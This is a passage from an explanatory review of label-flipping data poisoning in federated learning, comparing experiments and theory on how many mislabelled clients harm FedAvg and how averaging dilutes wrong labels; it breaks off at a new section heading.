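Tolpegin and colleagues tested source-to-target flipping on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of clothing in ten classes. They split each dataset iid across 50 clients, so a CIFAR-10 client had 1,000 training images, about 100 of them dogs. Five clients took part in each of the 200 rounds. Both models were convolutional networks. For each share of corrupted clients, they picked the corrupted clients at random, repeated the training ten times and averaged the results.

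The table gives the loss in source-class recall, in percentage points, for three of the six flips they tried.

| Corrupted share | Dog to cat (CIFAR-10) | Trouser to dress (Fashion-MNIST) | Shirt to T-shirt (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.12 | −1 |
| 4% | 3.21 | 0.42 | 2.19 |
| 10% | 7.92 | 2.27 | 7.34 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.41 | 9.81 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39 |

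The losses grow faster than the corrupted share. When the share triples from 10% to 30%, the loss for dogs grows more than sixfold. For trousers, the loss is small up to 20% and then jumps to 40 points.

With clean labels, the model recognised about 69% of dogs, so the loss of 69.2 points at a 40% share is the fall to zero recall described earlier. That loss alone should lower overall accuracy by 6.9 points, but accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, so the other classes must have gained about 30 points of recall between them. Most of this gain probably went to cats, because a model that never predicts "dog" cannot mistake a cat for one.

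At a 10% share, the damage stayed almost entirely within the two classes involved. Dog recall fell by 6.12 points, cat recall rose by 3.00 points, and the changes in the other eight classes added up to 0.17 points. This works out to a loss of about 0.3 points in overall accuracy, and the same calculation for the six flips gives losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points. Operators who watched only overall accuracy would probably miss a change that small. Tolpegin and colleagues add that the damage would be even harder to see with 100 classes or more, where losing a whole class would lower overall accuracy by about one point at most.

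Yin and colleagues measured a 17-point loss with one corrupted machine in ten, using a class map that made 10% of all labels wrong. Relabelling only the dogs at the same corrupted share made 1% of labels wrong, and the loss was 0.3 points. The datasets, models and training procedures also differed, so the two results aren't necessarily inconsistent.

Tolpegin and colleagues report two different losses for dogs at a 10% share, 7.92 points in one table and 6.12 in another. For airplanes relabelled as birds, the figures are 10.2 and 6.28. Both tables give averages over ten runs, and they do not explain the difference. The loss on CIFAR-10 at a 10% share is therefore best read as roughly 6 to 10 points.

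It is also hard to predict which classes will suffer most. Tolpegin and colleagues concluded that how often the clean model confuses two classes does not reliably predict the harm. It should do so if corrupted clients mainly change the answers for ambiguous images. The clean model mistook 200 of the 1,000 test dogs for cats but only 16 of the 1,000 airplanes for birds. Yet with 10% of clients corrupted, airplanes lost more recall than dogs in one table and about the same in the other. Trousers in Fashion-MNIST fit the expected pattern better, because the clean model rarely took them for dresses and they lost the least recall at 10%.

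### Why recall swings from round to round

The corrupted share of a round depends on which clients the server draws. If the server draws five clients and one is corrupted, that client gets a fifth of the weight, even if only 2% of the pool is corrupted. The table extends the earlier count of possible draws to other corrupted shares.

| Corrupted clients in the pool of 50 | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with a corrupted majority |
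|---|---|---|
| 1 (2%) | 10% | 0% |
| 2 (4%) | 19% | 0% |
| 5 (10%) | 42% | 0.5% |
| 10 (20%) | 69% | 5% |
| 15 (30%) | 85% | 15% |
| 20 (40%) | 93% | 31% |

When 10% of clients are corrupted, they are the majority in about one of the 200 rounds. At 40%, they are the majority in nearly a third of the rounds, and in those rounds most dogs are labelled "cat". This helps explain why the losses accelerate. Wrong labels also produce large gradients once the model has learned the correct ones, so a corrupted client can change the model substantially even late in training.

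Tolpegin and colleagues compared consecutive rounds from round 75 onwards to see how source-class recall changed with the number of corrupted clients. Recall fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when a round had three or four more corrupted clients than the one before, and rose by similar amounts when it had three or four fewer.

The last round therefore matters a great deal, because the model that comes out of it is the one people use. Tolpegin and colleagues sorted their final models by whether the last round had included a corrupted client:

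| Flip | Source-class recall, none in the last round | Source-class recall, at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | 82.45% | 73.90% |
| Automobile to truck | 89.40% | 77.30% |
| Dog to cat | 73.10% | 57.50% |
| Trouser to dress | 96.25% | 84.32% |
| Coat to shirt | 89.60% | 51.50% |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 73.15% | 49.80% |

The average gap was about 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 points on Fashion-MNIST. When the last round was clean, dog recall was at least as high as in a model trained entirely on clean labels, which was about 69%.

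This may also explain the conflicting figures for dogs. If 42% of runs end with a corrupted client in the last round and lose 15.6 points as a result, a ten-run average has a standard error of about 2.4 points from chance alone, which is more than the 1.8-point difference between the two reported losses.

Sampling does not explain everything. At a 40% share, about a third of rounds have at most one corrupted client, so roughly three runs in ten should have ended on such a round. If recall had recovered in those runs, the ten-run average would have been above zero. Apparently one such round was not enough to undo the damage at that share.

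Small rounds also make the results look worse than they might be in a larger system. When 10% of clients are corrupted, the corrupted share of a five-client round has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If the server drew 50 clients from a pool of 500, the standard deviation would be about 4 points. The swings should then be much smaller, and so should the average loss, because the loss grows faster than the corrupted share. Tolpegin and colleagues did not vary the number of clients per round to test this.

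### What happens when the corruption starts late or stops early

The damage fades once the corrupted clients are gone. In one set of tests, Tolpegin and colleagues let them take part only in the first 75 rounds. Source-class recall fell during those rounds and recovered quickly afterwards, and the final models had roughly the same recall as models trained without corruption. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to catch up. This agrees with the simple model of training described earlier, in which the honest clients pull the global model back as soon as the opposing pull disappears.

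Corruption that began only at round 75 did more lasting harm, because no clean period followed it. Source-class recall still rose in rounds with fewer corrupted clients, but in a CIFAR-10 test the final model's recall was about 10% lower than a clean model's. A labelling fault in the last few rounds can therefore affect the finished model, even though the same fault may leave no trace if it occurs early and is repaired.

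The damage also depends on how often corrupted clients take part. In a further test, Tolpegin and colleagues gave corrupted clients a 60% to 90% chance of filling each place in a round from round 75 onwards. When at least 10% of the pool was corrupted, recall fell by more than 20 points, averaged over the remaining rounds and three runs. Below 10%, the change made little difference because there were too few corrupted clients to fill the places. The larger losses are weak evidence about a true minority, since the corrupted clients had most of the weight in many rounds. But uneven participation can arise by accident. Google's keyboard, for instance, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi. If phones with the same labelling fault charge at the same times, they could dominate some rounds.

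### Federations with few members

Some federations have only a handful of member institutions, so a single bad one is a large share of the total. In *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell four types of Raspberry Pi apart by their processing speed, with data spread over five organisations. FedAvg's accuracy was almost 100% with clean labels. It stayed above 90% when up to half of one organisation's labels were wrong, but fell to between 20% and 40% when most or all of them were.

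One corrupted organisation in five is 20%, which is more than most people would call a small minority. The organisations also had different mixes of computers, so the faulty one may have held an unusually large share of the data for some types of computer. The result is still relevant to a group of five hospitals, because even one faulty hospital would make up 20% of the group.

### Experiments from 2026

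The main experiments behind this view date from 2018 to 2021 and used models trained from scratch. Many systems now start from a model already trained on a large central dataset. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested source-to-target flipping in this setting in *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which they prepared for a summer school in October 2026.

They first trained an image network centrally to recognise ten kinds of simple drawing, such as circles, stars and donuts, and it reached 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients then continued training it with FedAvg for 50 rounds, with all ten taking part in every round. The clients trained only the network's last layer, about 1.3% of its parameters. The corrupted clients relabelled all their circles as donuts.

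| Corrupted clients | Share of FedAvg weight | Share of all circles relabelled | Test circles classified as donuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

Corrupting one or five clients in ten had no measurable effect, while corrupting three did some damage. This happened because the clients held different mixes of drawings, and Perifanis and Pavlidis chose the corrupted clients afresh for each test. The three happened to hold most of the circles, whereas the five held only about a fifth. The harm followed the share of circles with the wrong label, as one would expect if FedAvg fits the pooled labels of all clients.

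This result only slightly weakens the case for damage at a 10% share. The single corrupted client had just 31 of the 1,381 circles, so the test shows what happens when 2% of a class has wrong labels. It does not show what would happen at 10%, the share of each class that Tolpegin and colleagues relabelled when they corrupted a tenth of their clients.

The design also favoured the honest labels. The model already recognised circles before the federated rounds began, and 403 of the 500 test circles came from the data it had learned them from. Most of the network was frozen, so the corrupted clients could not change the features it used. With three corrupted clients, the error rate was still rising slowly when training stopped. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting only once, so small differences between the rows mean little.

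Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, studied models that generate images of a requested class, such as "dog", instead of classifying images. They trained the models with FedAvg on 50 clients, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer. Corrupted clients relabelled one class as another that looks similar, such as cats as dogs.

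If five of the 50 clients do this and the classes are equally large, about 9% of the images labelled "dog" show cats. Shah and Ghosh derived that the generated "dogs" should move closer to cats in proportion to this percentage, while their distance from real dogs should grow only with the square of the percentage. At 9%, that distance should therefore still be small.

Their measurements with 9% of the target class mislabelled do not match the prediction well. On CIFAR-10, a statistical measure of the distance between image distributions rose from 0.52 with clean labels to 54.27 at 9%. On MNIST it rose from 0.21 to 18.42 at 9%, but was lower, at 15.06, when 23% of the class was mislabelled. The generated images also moved slightly away from the source class at 9%, not towards it as predicted. One possible reason is that the clean figure compares images from a single generator, while the others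 compare two separately trained generators, which would differ somewhat even with perfect labels. The experiment suggests that mislabelling about a tenth of a class may affect generated images, but it gives no accuracy figures to compare with those for classifiers.

### How strong the evidence is below 5%

The main weakness of this case is that the measured harm almost disappears at the smallest shares of corrupted clients. With one corrupted client in 50, Tolpegin and colleagues found recall losses of 0 points for dogs, 0.12 for trousers and 0.61 for coats, and a one-point gain for shirts. So in most of the six settings, a 2% share did not visibly reduce recall for the class that the corrupted client had relabelled.

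The experiment could still have missed a small loss. A single mislabelled client among 50 takes part in only a tenth of the rounds, so on average it is in the last round of one run in ten. If the dog class then loses about 15 points, as it did at a 10% share, the expected loss is 1.5 points, and an average of ten runs has a standard error of about the same size. The experiment could therefore rule out a large average loss at 2%, but could not distinguish a loss of one or two points from none. It also does not rule out an occasional large loss in a run where the client is drawn in the last round.

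With 4% of clients corrupted, the losses range from 0.42 points for trousers to 7.16 for coats. The only other result for a share this low is from Yin and colleagues, who measured an 11-point drop in accuracy with two of 40 machines corrupted, but their linear model had probably not finished training. The claim that a few per cent of clients cause serious harm therefore depends on results for a few classes and models. The evidence is stronger at 10%, where Tolpegin and colleagues found losses of at least 2 points in the relabelled class for all six flips. How much that matters in practice depends partly on whether one client in ten is ever likely to be corrupted, which researchers on the other side of the debate doubt.

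## The case that averaging dilutes mislabelled clients

In 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that nobody could corrupt more than a tiny share of a large federation, and that so few clients would barely affect a plain average. In 2024 Peng and colleagues argued mathematically that a wrong label can change a client's gradient only by a limited amount, which averaging reduces further. They didn't assume that the corrupted share was tiny, and they tested their argument with one corrupted client in ten.

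### The cost of corrupting many clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that other researchers had assumed unrealistically high shares of corrupted clients. Leading papers on attacks let the attacker control up to 25% of clients, and papers on defences allowed for up to 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be 250 million Android devices. They estimated that a cheap phone costs about $25, which would put the price of that many at more than $6 billion.

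An attacker could hijack other people's phones instead, but would then have to evade Android's malware checks. An attacker who managed this could make money more directly from bank fraud or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues thought it more plausible that an attacker could control a double-digit percentage of clients if they worked for the company behind the app. But such an insider could probably control the server too, and would not need to tamper with labels.

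They concluded that an attacker could realistically mislabel the data of at most 0.1% of clients, or tamper with the parameters of at most 0.01%. The second limit is lower because tampering requires breaking into the device. Both limits are informed judgements based on surveys of federated learning and discussions among experts, not measurements. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs federated learning systems. On Gboard, 0.1% of installations would still be a million phones.

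### One corrupted client in a thousand

Shejwalkar and colleagues then measured how much 0.1% of clients could harm a model trained with plain averaging. They tested handwritten characters from FEMNIST, photographs from CIFAR-10, and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes. Honest clients held different mixes of classes. Corrupted clients changed every label, either by mapping each class to another or by using the label to which a stand-in model gave the lowest probability.

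The table gives the set-up and the results. The share of rounds with a corrupted client follows from the other figures.

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Corrupted clients | 34 | 1 | 5 |
| Clients per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds with a corrupted client | about 5% | 2.5% | about 2.5% |
| Examples on an average honest client | about 20 | 50 | about 37 |
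| Examples on a corrupted client | 20,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Accuracy, clean | 83.4% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy, corrupted | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.3% |

The losses of 2, 1.5 and 0.1 percentage points are small, especially since each corrupted client had hundreds or even a thousand times as many examples as an honest one. Shejwalkar and colleagues had given each corrupted client extra copies of real examples with some noise added. The 34 corrupted FEMNIST clients held 680,000 mislabelled images between them, slightly more than the whole original dataset. So although only one client in a thousand was corrupted, about half of all the labels were wrong.

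Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small losses to how the server samples clients. Most rounds include no corrupted client, which gives the honest clients time to repair the model. The averaging step probably helped too. As they describe it, the server doesn't weight clients by dataset size, so a corrupted client among 50 would get 2% of the weight however much data it held. FedAvg's usual weighting would have given it about 95%, because the other 49 clients in a FEMNIST round hold only about 980 examples in total.

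Their measure of harm also makes losses look smaller. They compared the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round, with and without corrupted clients. When 0.1% of clients are corrupted, at least 95% of rounds include none of them, so the model had probably recovered from its last corrupted client by its best round, and temporary damage hardly affects the result. Tolpegin and colleagues instead measured the final model, which did worse when the last round included a corrupted client. An operator who tests every round's model on clean data and keeps the best one would see losses like those in the table, but one who keeps the last model might see larger ones.

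The figures for FEMNIST are also uncertain. The paper's introduction gives the loss as 2 points, but the results section puts it at about 5, from a clean accuracy of 82.3%. For tampered parameters on 0.01% of clients, the introduction gives a loss of 10 points and the results section about 2. The clean accuracy for Purchase is 85.4% in one place and 81.2% in another, a gap far larger than the 0.1-point loss.

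It matters whether the FEMNIST loss is 2 points or 5. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe both as small, but elsewhere in the paper they call a drop of 3 to 7 points, from 85% accuracy to between 78% and 82%, significant for a commercial service because a competitor could profit from it. They add that the service's operators might never notice such a drop, because they would not know what accuracy they could have had.

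### Limiting how much data a client can use

Real phones could not train on 20,000 examples in one round, so Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested smaller amounts. They varied the corrupted clients' datasets from the size of an average honest client's to 10,000 times that. They considered datasets of up to 100 times the average realistic, or about 2,000 images for FEMNIST. Within that limit, they reported negligible harm to a plain average even with 10% of clients corrupted. They concluded that capping the size of each client's dataset would be a simple and highly effective defence against mislabelled data.

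A cap works because clients train for a fixed number of epochs, so a client with more data takes more steps between averages. In the FEMNIST experiment, clients trained for five epochs in batches of ten. An honest client with 20 images takes 10 steps per round, while a corrupted client with 20,000 images takes 10,000, all on wrong labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that as a corrupted client's mislabelled dataset grew, its update became steadily larger and fitted correctly labelled data less and less well.

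A client whose only fault is its labels runs the training code unmodified, so a cap built into that code would apply to it. But if the server weights clients by dataset size, the cap would have to be much lower than 100 times the average. In a FEMNIST round with 50 clients, a corrupted client with 2,000 images would still get 67% of the weight. Capping every client at 20 images would reduce this to 2%, but would also discard data from the most active honest users.

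It is hard to judge from the paper how well a cap protects a plain average. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that with up to 1% of clients corrupted, the harm on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 was negligible even at 1,000 times the average size. That is 20,000 and 50,000 examples respectively, the same sizes that produced the losses in the table. But in summarizing the same tests, they also call the losses under plain averaging "non-trivial and dataset dependent". The larger losses were presumably on Purchase, since they do not list it among the negligible cases.

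Shejwalkar and colleagues ran two further tests with the corrupted share kept at 1%. In the first, varying the number of clients per round did not noticeably change the effect of mislabelled data, which they attributed to the expected corrupted share staying the same. Their measure, the highest accuracy in any round, would not reveal the swings in recall that Tolpegin and colleagues saw with five clients per round. In the second, when honest FEMNIST clients had about 200 images each instead of 20, mislabelled data did almost no harm to a plain average. This fits the earlier point that wrong labels matter less when correct ones are plentiful.

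Clients that mislabel data by accident usually hold an ordinary amount of it, since there is no reason to expect a user who tags photographs wrongly to have a thousand times as many as anyone else. The tests with ordinary dataset sizes are therefore more relevant to accidents than the headline results are, and plain averaging does better in them.

### Federations of institutions

Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested a federation of 50 institutions, such as banks or hospitals, that all take part in every round. They assumed that each institution trains on its own customers' or patients' data and that a small percentage of these people supply mislabelled data. Whether the bad data were spread evenly over the institutions or concentrated in a few, the plain average lost almost no accuracy, and they called data poisoning "completely ineffective" in this setting.

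This seems to contradict Tolpegin and colleagues, who also used 50 clients and found clear losses. The two experiments differ in almost everything else.

| | Tolpegin and colleagues (2020) | Shejwalkar and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in each round | 5 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Corrupted share | 2% to 40% | Very small (one institution in 50 in their example) |
| Labels changed | One class | All classes |
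| Measure of harm | Source-class recall of the final model | Highest overall accuracy in any round |

The difference in the share of corrupted clients is enough to explain the different results. One institution in 50 is 2%, and Tolpegin and colleagues also found almost no loss of recall at that share.

Measuring only overall accuracy would also be enough to make the harm look negligible at somewhat higher shares of corrupted clients. When Tolpegin and colleagues corrupted 10% of clients, recall for dogs fell by 6 to 10 points, but overall accuracy fell by only about 0.3 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues treated losses below one point as negligible, so by their standard that experiment would have shown no real harm.

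The number of institutions taking part in each round probably matters less. A single corrupted institution always has 2% of the weight when every institution takes part. If the server instead samples five per round, that weight varies but still averages 2%.

The finding therefore applies to overall accuracy when about one institution in 50 is bad. Shejwalkar and colleagues deliberately left out attacks on a single class, and they acknowledge that label flipping can plant a backdoor (a hidden rule that makes the model misclassify certain inputs) even in systems with strong defences.

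### Why a wrong label can only do so much

Peng and colleagues dropped the assumption that corrupted clients are rare. In their setup, each client computes a gradient on its own data at every step, and the server averages the gradients and updates the global model once. Their analysis depends on two quantities.

- **Heterogeneity, ξ,** is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the mean gradient of all honest clients. It is near zero when the honest clients' data are iid and plentiful, and large when their data differ.
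- **Disturbance, A,** is the largest distance between any corrupted client's gradient and that same honest mean. It measures how far wrong labels can pull a client away from the others.

Let $g_h$ be the mean gradient of the honest clients and $g_c$ that of the corrupted ones. The server's average differs from the honest mean by

$$(1-\delta)\,g_h + \delta\,g_c - g_h = \delta\,(g_c - g_h)$$

The length of this difference is at most $\delta A$. Training settles where the server's average is zero, so the honest gradient there also has length at most $\delta A$. If $A$ is finite, a small corrupted share therefore leaves the model close to a point where the honest gradient is zero.

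A is not always finite. A client that can send arbitrary numbers, as in the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, can make A arbitrarily large. Wrong labels can also make A very large when the model predicts a quantity instead of a class. With squared error, the gradient is proportional to the gap between the prediction and the label, so a house price typed with three extra zeros makes the gradient about a thousand times too large.

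Softmax regression prevents this. Its gradient for each class is the input multiplied by $p_i - y_i$, the output gradient derived earlier, which always lies between −1 and 1. A wrong label can change which class has $y_i = 1$, but cannot push the multiplier outside that range. Peng and colleagues used this to prove that, when inputs contain no negative numbers (pixel brightness, for example),

$$A \le 2\sqrt{K}\,\max_w \lVert \bar{a}_w \rVert$$

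Here $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar{a}_w$ is the average input on client $w$. With ten classes, A is at most about 6.3 times the size of the largest average input.

This limit is loose. With one client in ten corrupted (δ = 0.1), it allows the honest gradient to be up to 0.63 times the size of that average input when training settles. The same method shows that an honest gradient can never exceed about 3.2 times that size, so the remaining gradient could in principle be a fifth of the largest possible. The result bounds the harm from wrong labels but does not guarantee that it will be small.

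The full theorem covers training with random batches and momentum (a running average of past gradients). It states that the squared length of the honest gradient, averaged over all steps of training, is

$$O(\delta^2 A^2)$$

plus terms that shrink towards zero as training goes on. The $O$ means "at most some constant times". The squared error grows with δ², as it does in the simple model of two bowls described earlier, but here the loss need not be bowl-shaped.

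### The best any server could do

Peng and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction. No matter how the server combines what it receives, there are cases in which the squared honest gradient is at least of the order

$$\Omega\!\left(\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)\right)$$

where Ω means "at least some constant times". The only condition is that the method must not know in advance which clients are corrupted.

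The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose nine of ten hospitals send similar gradients and the tenth sends a different one. In one situation, the tenth hospital has wrong labels and the other nine have correct ones. In the other, the tenth has correct labels but unusual patients, and one of the nine similar hospitals has wrong labels.

The server receives the same ten gradients in both situations, so it ends up with the same model. The honest hospitals' mean gradients in the two situations differ by $\delta c$, where $c$ is the smaller of A and ξ. In at least one situation, their mean gradient at that model must therefore have a length of at least $\delta c/2$.

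The smaller of A and ξ matters because the confusion requires both. If honest hospitals all have similar patients, ξ is close to zero and a hospital that stands out must have something wrong with it. A good method could then ignore that hospital, and the lower bound is close to zero. The plain average still includes it and has an error bound of $\delta^2 A^2$, so a better method may exist. If honest hospitals differ from one another as much as a mislabelled one differs from them, ξ is about as large as A and the plain average is order-optimal, meaning that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

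Peng and colleagues show that softmax regression meets this condition in an extreme case, where each honest client holds examples of only one class and no two honest clients share a class. With nine honest clients and ten classes, however, their formulas allow ξ to be as small as 0.8 times the size of the largest average input, and A to be as large as 6.3 times that size. The upper bound on the squared error could therefore be about 60 times $\delta^2\xi^2$ without contradicting the claim. When they trained real models on data divided in this way, they found that A and ξ were close to each other.

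When A and ξ are both large, the lower bound is large too, so the plain average may do badly even though it is order-optimal (about as good as any other method).

### One mislabelled client in ten

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten clients, one of them corrupted. They tried an iid split of the data, a mildly uneven split, and an extreme split in which each client held a single class.

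For softmax regression on the MNIST digits, the results followed the theory. With iid data, the robust aggregation rules largely eliminated the drop in accuracy described earlier for plain averaging. When each client held one class, all the methods fell well short of clean training, but plain averaging did best. It also did best in the one-class case for two neural networks, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. With two or three corrupted clients in ten, accuracy fell further under every method, and plain averaging was still generally ahead in the one-class case.

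Plain averaging did best in the one-class tests, but even a server that identified the corrupted client and ignored it would have lost about ten points of accuracy. If that client holds all the 3s and labels them as 6s, no honest client has any 3s to train on, so the model never learns one of the ten digits.

Peng and colleagues ran a more detailed test, varying how unevenly the digits were divided among clients and how many of the corrupted client's labels were wrong. They trained a small neural network on MNIST and flipped the corrupted client's labels with a set probability, using a map from one class to another. A parameter β controlled how the data was divided. Clients held similar mixes of digits at β = 5 and had very few digits in common at β = 0.01. The table shows how many points of accuracy the plain average lost.

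| β | Accuracy, clean | Loss, 40% flipped | Loss, 60% flipped | Loss, 80% flipped | Loss, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.4% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 94.4% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 94.1% | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 10.8 |
| 0.05 | 94.7% | −0.1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.03 | 94.3% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | 94.6% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 9.5 |

The top two rows are the best evidence for dilution at a realistic scale for a small federation. One client in ten had all its labels wrong, and accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. The other nine clients held correctly labelled examples of the same digits, so their updates outweighed the corrupted client's in the average. In the lower rows, the corrupted client held a large share of the examples of some digits, leaving few correctly labelled ones to offset its effect, and the drop in accuracy rose to around ten points.

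The middle columns are relevant to accidental mislabelling, because a careless client rarely gets every label wrong. With 40% of the corrupted client's labels flipped, or 4% of all labels, plain averaging never lost more than about 0.4 points of accuracy, however unevenly the digits were divided. Each entry comes from a single accuracy figure without an error range, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the jump to around ten points is far too large to be noise.

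Flipped labels also had little effect on overall performance in other experiments. A 2026 review by Nguyen and colleagues collected results from papers that proposed defences, several of which include a plain average for comparison. In a 2024 experiment by Erdol and colleagues on CIFAR-10, FedAvg's accuracy was 76.90% with no corrupted clients, 76.96% when 10% of clients flipped labels and 75.27% when 20% did. When 20% of clients sent false updates instead, it fell to 57.13%. In a 2022 experiment by Alkhunaizi and colleagues on chest X-rays, flipped labels on 10% of clients lowered FedAvg's AUC from 0.70 to 0.69. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The review does not specify which labels the clients flipped in either experiment, and neither result shows whether the model got worse on any single class.

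The same review also cites a paper by Bhagoji and colleagues as direct evidence that averaging can dilute poisoned data. That passage is about backdoors, where the attacker wants particular inputs misclassified. It supports the idea of dilution, but it does not measure how much accuracy a plain average loses when some clients' labels are shuffled or flipped. Nguyen and colleagues do not take dilution for granted. Elsewhere in the review they describe MNIST as highly sensitive to mislabelled clients, which is hard to reconcile with the top two rows of the table.

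### How far the theory applies to FedAvg

Peng and colleagues' theorem covers one gradient step between averages, whereas FedAvg clients take many. After the first step, a corrupted client computes its gradients on a model that its own wrong labels have already changed.

Part of the argument also applies to FedAvg. If no gradient can be longer than $G$, a client that takes $s$ steps of size $\eta$ cannot end up further than $\eta s G$ from the global model, so its wrong labels can move the average only a limited distance in one round. But this limit grows with the number of steps, and a client with 1,000 times as much data takes 1,000 times as many. The dataset cap that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend keeps $s$ small, a restriction the theory lacks. Peng and colleagues did not need a cap, because they assumed that all clients hold the same number of examples. Neither argument establishes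 where the global model would settle after many rounds of FedAvg.

No one has proved that A is finite for neural networks. The gradient for an early layer depends on the parameters of the later layers, so it has no fixed maximum. Peng and colleagues measured A while training their networks and found that it stayed within bounds, but this is evidence only about those networks.

The theory also bounds gradients rather than accuracy, so it can overstate or understate the harm to a model's predictions. With iid data, the bound $\delta^2 A^2$ applies to neural networks whenever A is finite, just as it does to softmax regression, yet only softmax regression lost noticeable accuracy under the plain average. Relabelling only dogs as cats produces a small A, because nine tenths of the corrupted client's labels are still correct. The theory then predicts a small error, and overall accuracy barely changes,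 but both measures hide a much larger fall in recall for dogs.

### Small federations and accidents

Peng and colleagues criticised earlier work by Shejwalkar and colleagues for considering such small corrupted shares and for lacking a theoretical analysis. The criticism matters most for federations of institutions, which Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves estimate have between 2 and 100 members. In any federation with fewer than 1,000 members, a single bad client is already more than 0.1% of the total. One bad hospital makes up 2% of a federation of 50 and 10% of a federation of ten.

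Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an outsider is unlikely to take over an institution, because institutions are bound by contract and have professionally maintained software. They also suggest that an institution could inspect the data it collects and remove mislabelled examples. Inspection is reasonable protection against bad data from individual customers, but it does not help when the institution itself is the source of the error. If a hospital's staff have all learned to apply a diagnostic code wrongly, they would check the labels by the same mistaken rule.

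For a group of ten hospitals, the experiments of Peng and colleagues are a better guide than the 0.1% tests. They suggest that a mislabelled hospital causes little loss of overall accuracy if the hospitals see similar patients, but a serious loss if it is the only one that treats some condition. The danger increases in smaller groups, as in the five-organisation experiment by Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues.

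Accidents are a problem for the cost argument in large federations too. The 0.1% limit is an estimate of what an attacker could afford at $25 a phone, but clients can mislabel data by accident without anyone paying for it. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a server trying to detect bad updates cannot distinguish deliberate corruption from an arbitrary system failure, yet their case for small shares of corrupted clients rests entirely on the difficulty of deliberate corruption. They did not estimate how many clients mislabel their data by mistake, and Peng and colleagues chose the corrupted shares for their experiments without measuring any in practice.

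Individual carelessness usually affects some of a client's labels, and different people make different mistakes, so averaging should dilute these errors well. A software fault is more dangerous because it can cause the same error on many clients at once. For example, an update to a photo app with a billion users might swap the "keep" and "delete" labels on 100 million phones. Correct labels from the other 900 million could still outweigh the error, but only if those phones held enough examples of the same kinds of photograph.

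## Whether shuffled or flipped labels do more harm

Two groups of corrupted clients with the same number of wrong labels can do different amounts of harm, depending on whether their errors follow the same pattern. Shuffled labels follow no pattern, whereas ten hospitals whose software enters "healthy" for every patient all mislabel sick patients in the same way.

### The label mixture at a 30% share

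The mixture formula given earlier describes what a global model would learn from each kind of corruption if it had unlimited data. Suppose the corrupted share is δ = 0.3, the ten classes are balanced, all clients are the same size, and the image is a clearly written 7. The honest clients contribute 0.7 to the probability of label 7. A shuffled client is equally likely to give the image any of the ten labels, so shuffling adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the probability of every label, including 7. The model would therefore assign 0.73 to 7 and 0.03 to each wrong label.

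Single-label flipping gives the same result on average if each client draws its label independently, because about a tenth of the corrupted clients then flip to each label. But the draw is usually uneven, and if six of 30 corrupted clients draw the same label, that label gets 0.06 instead of 0.03.

The other corruptions concentrate their errors on one wrong label per class.

| Corruption at δ = 0.3 | Wrong labels overall | True label | Strongest wrong label | Classes affected | Share at which a wrong label draws level |
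|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shuffling | 27% | 0.73 | 0.03 | All ten | 100% |
| Single-label flipping, targets spread evenly | 27% | 0.73 | 0.03 | All ten | 100% |
| Single-label flipping, same target everywhere | 27% | 0.70 | 0.30 | Nine | 50% |
| Source-to-target flipping | 3% | 0.70 | 0.30 | One | 50% |
| Class-map flipping | 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | All ten | 50% |

Source-to-target flipping therefore brings one class much closer to its tipping point and leaves the other nine correctly labeled. Shuffling weakens every class a little. Class-map flipping should be the most harmful of the five, since it affects every class and always replaces a given class's label with the same wrong one.

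The difference is clearer for ambiguous images, such as a scrawled digit that honest clients label a 1 in 52% of cases and a 7 in 48%. Shuffling leaves the 1 ahead, 0.394 to 0.366, because it adds the same 0.03 to both. If the corrupted clients relabel all their 1s as 7s, the 7 leads by 0.636 to 0.364.

Wrong labels also take more data to outweigh when the corrupted clients agree on them. In the worst-case bounds of Zhu and colleagues, if 30% of clients are corrupted, the training set must be about 2 times as large to compensate for shuffled labels, and 6.25 times as large if those clients agree on a wrong label.

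The formula gives no reason why shuffling and evenly spread single-label flipping should do different amounts of harm.

### A direct comparison

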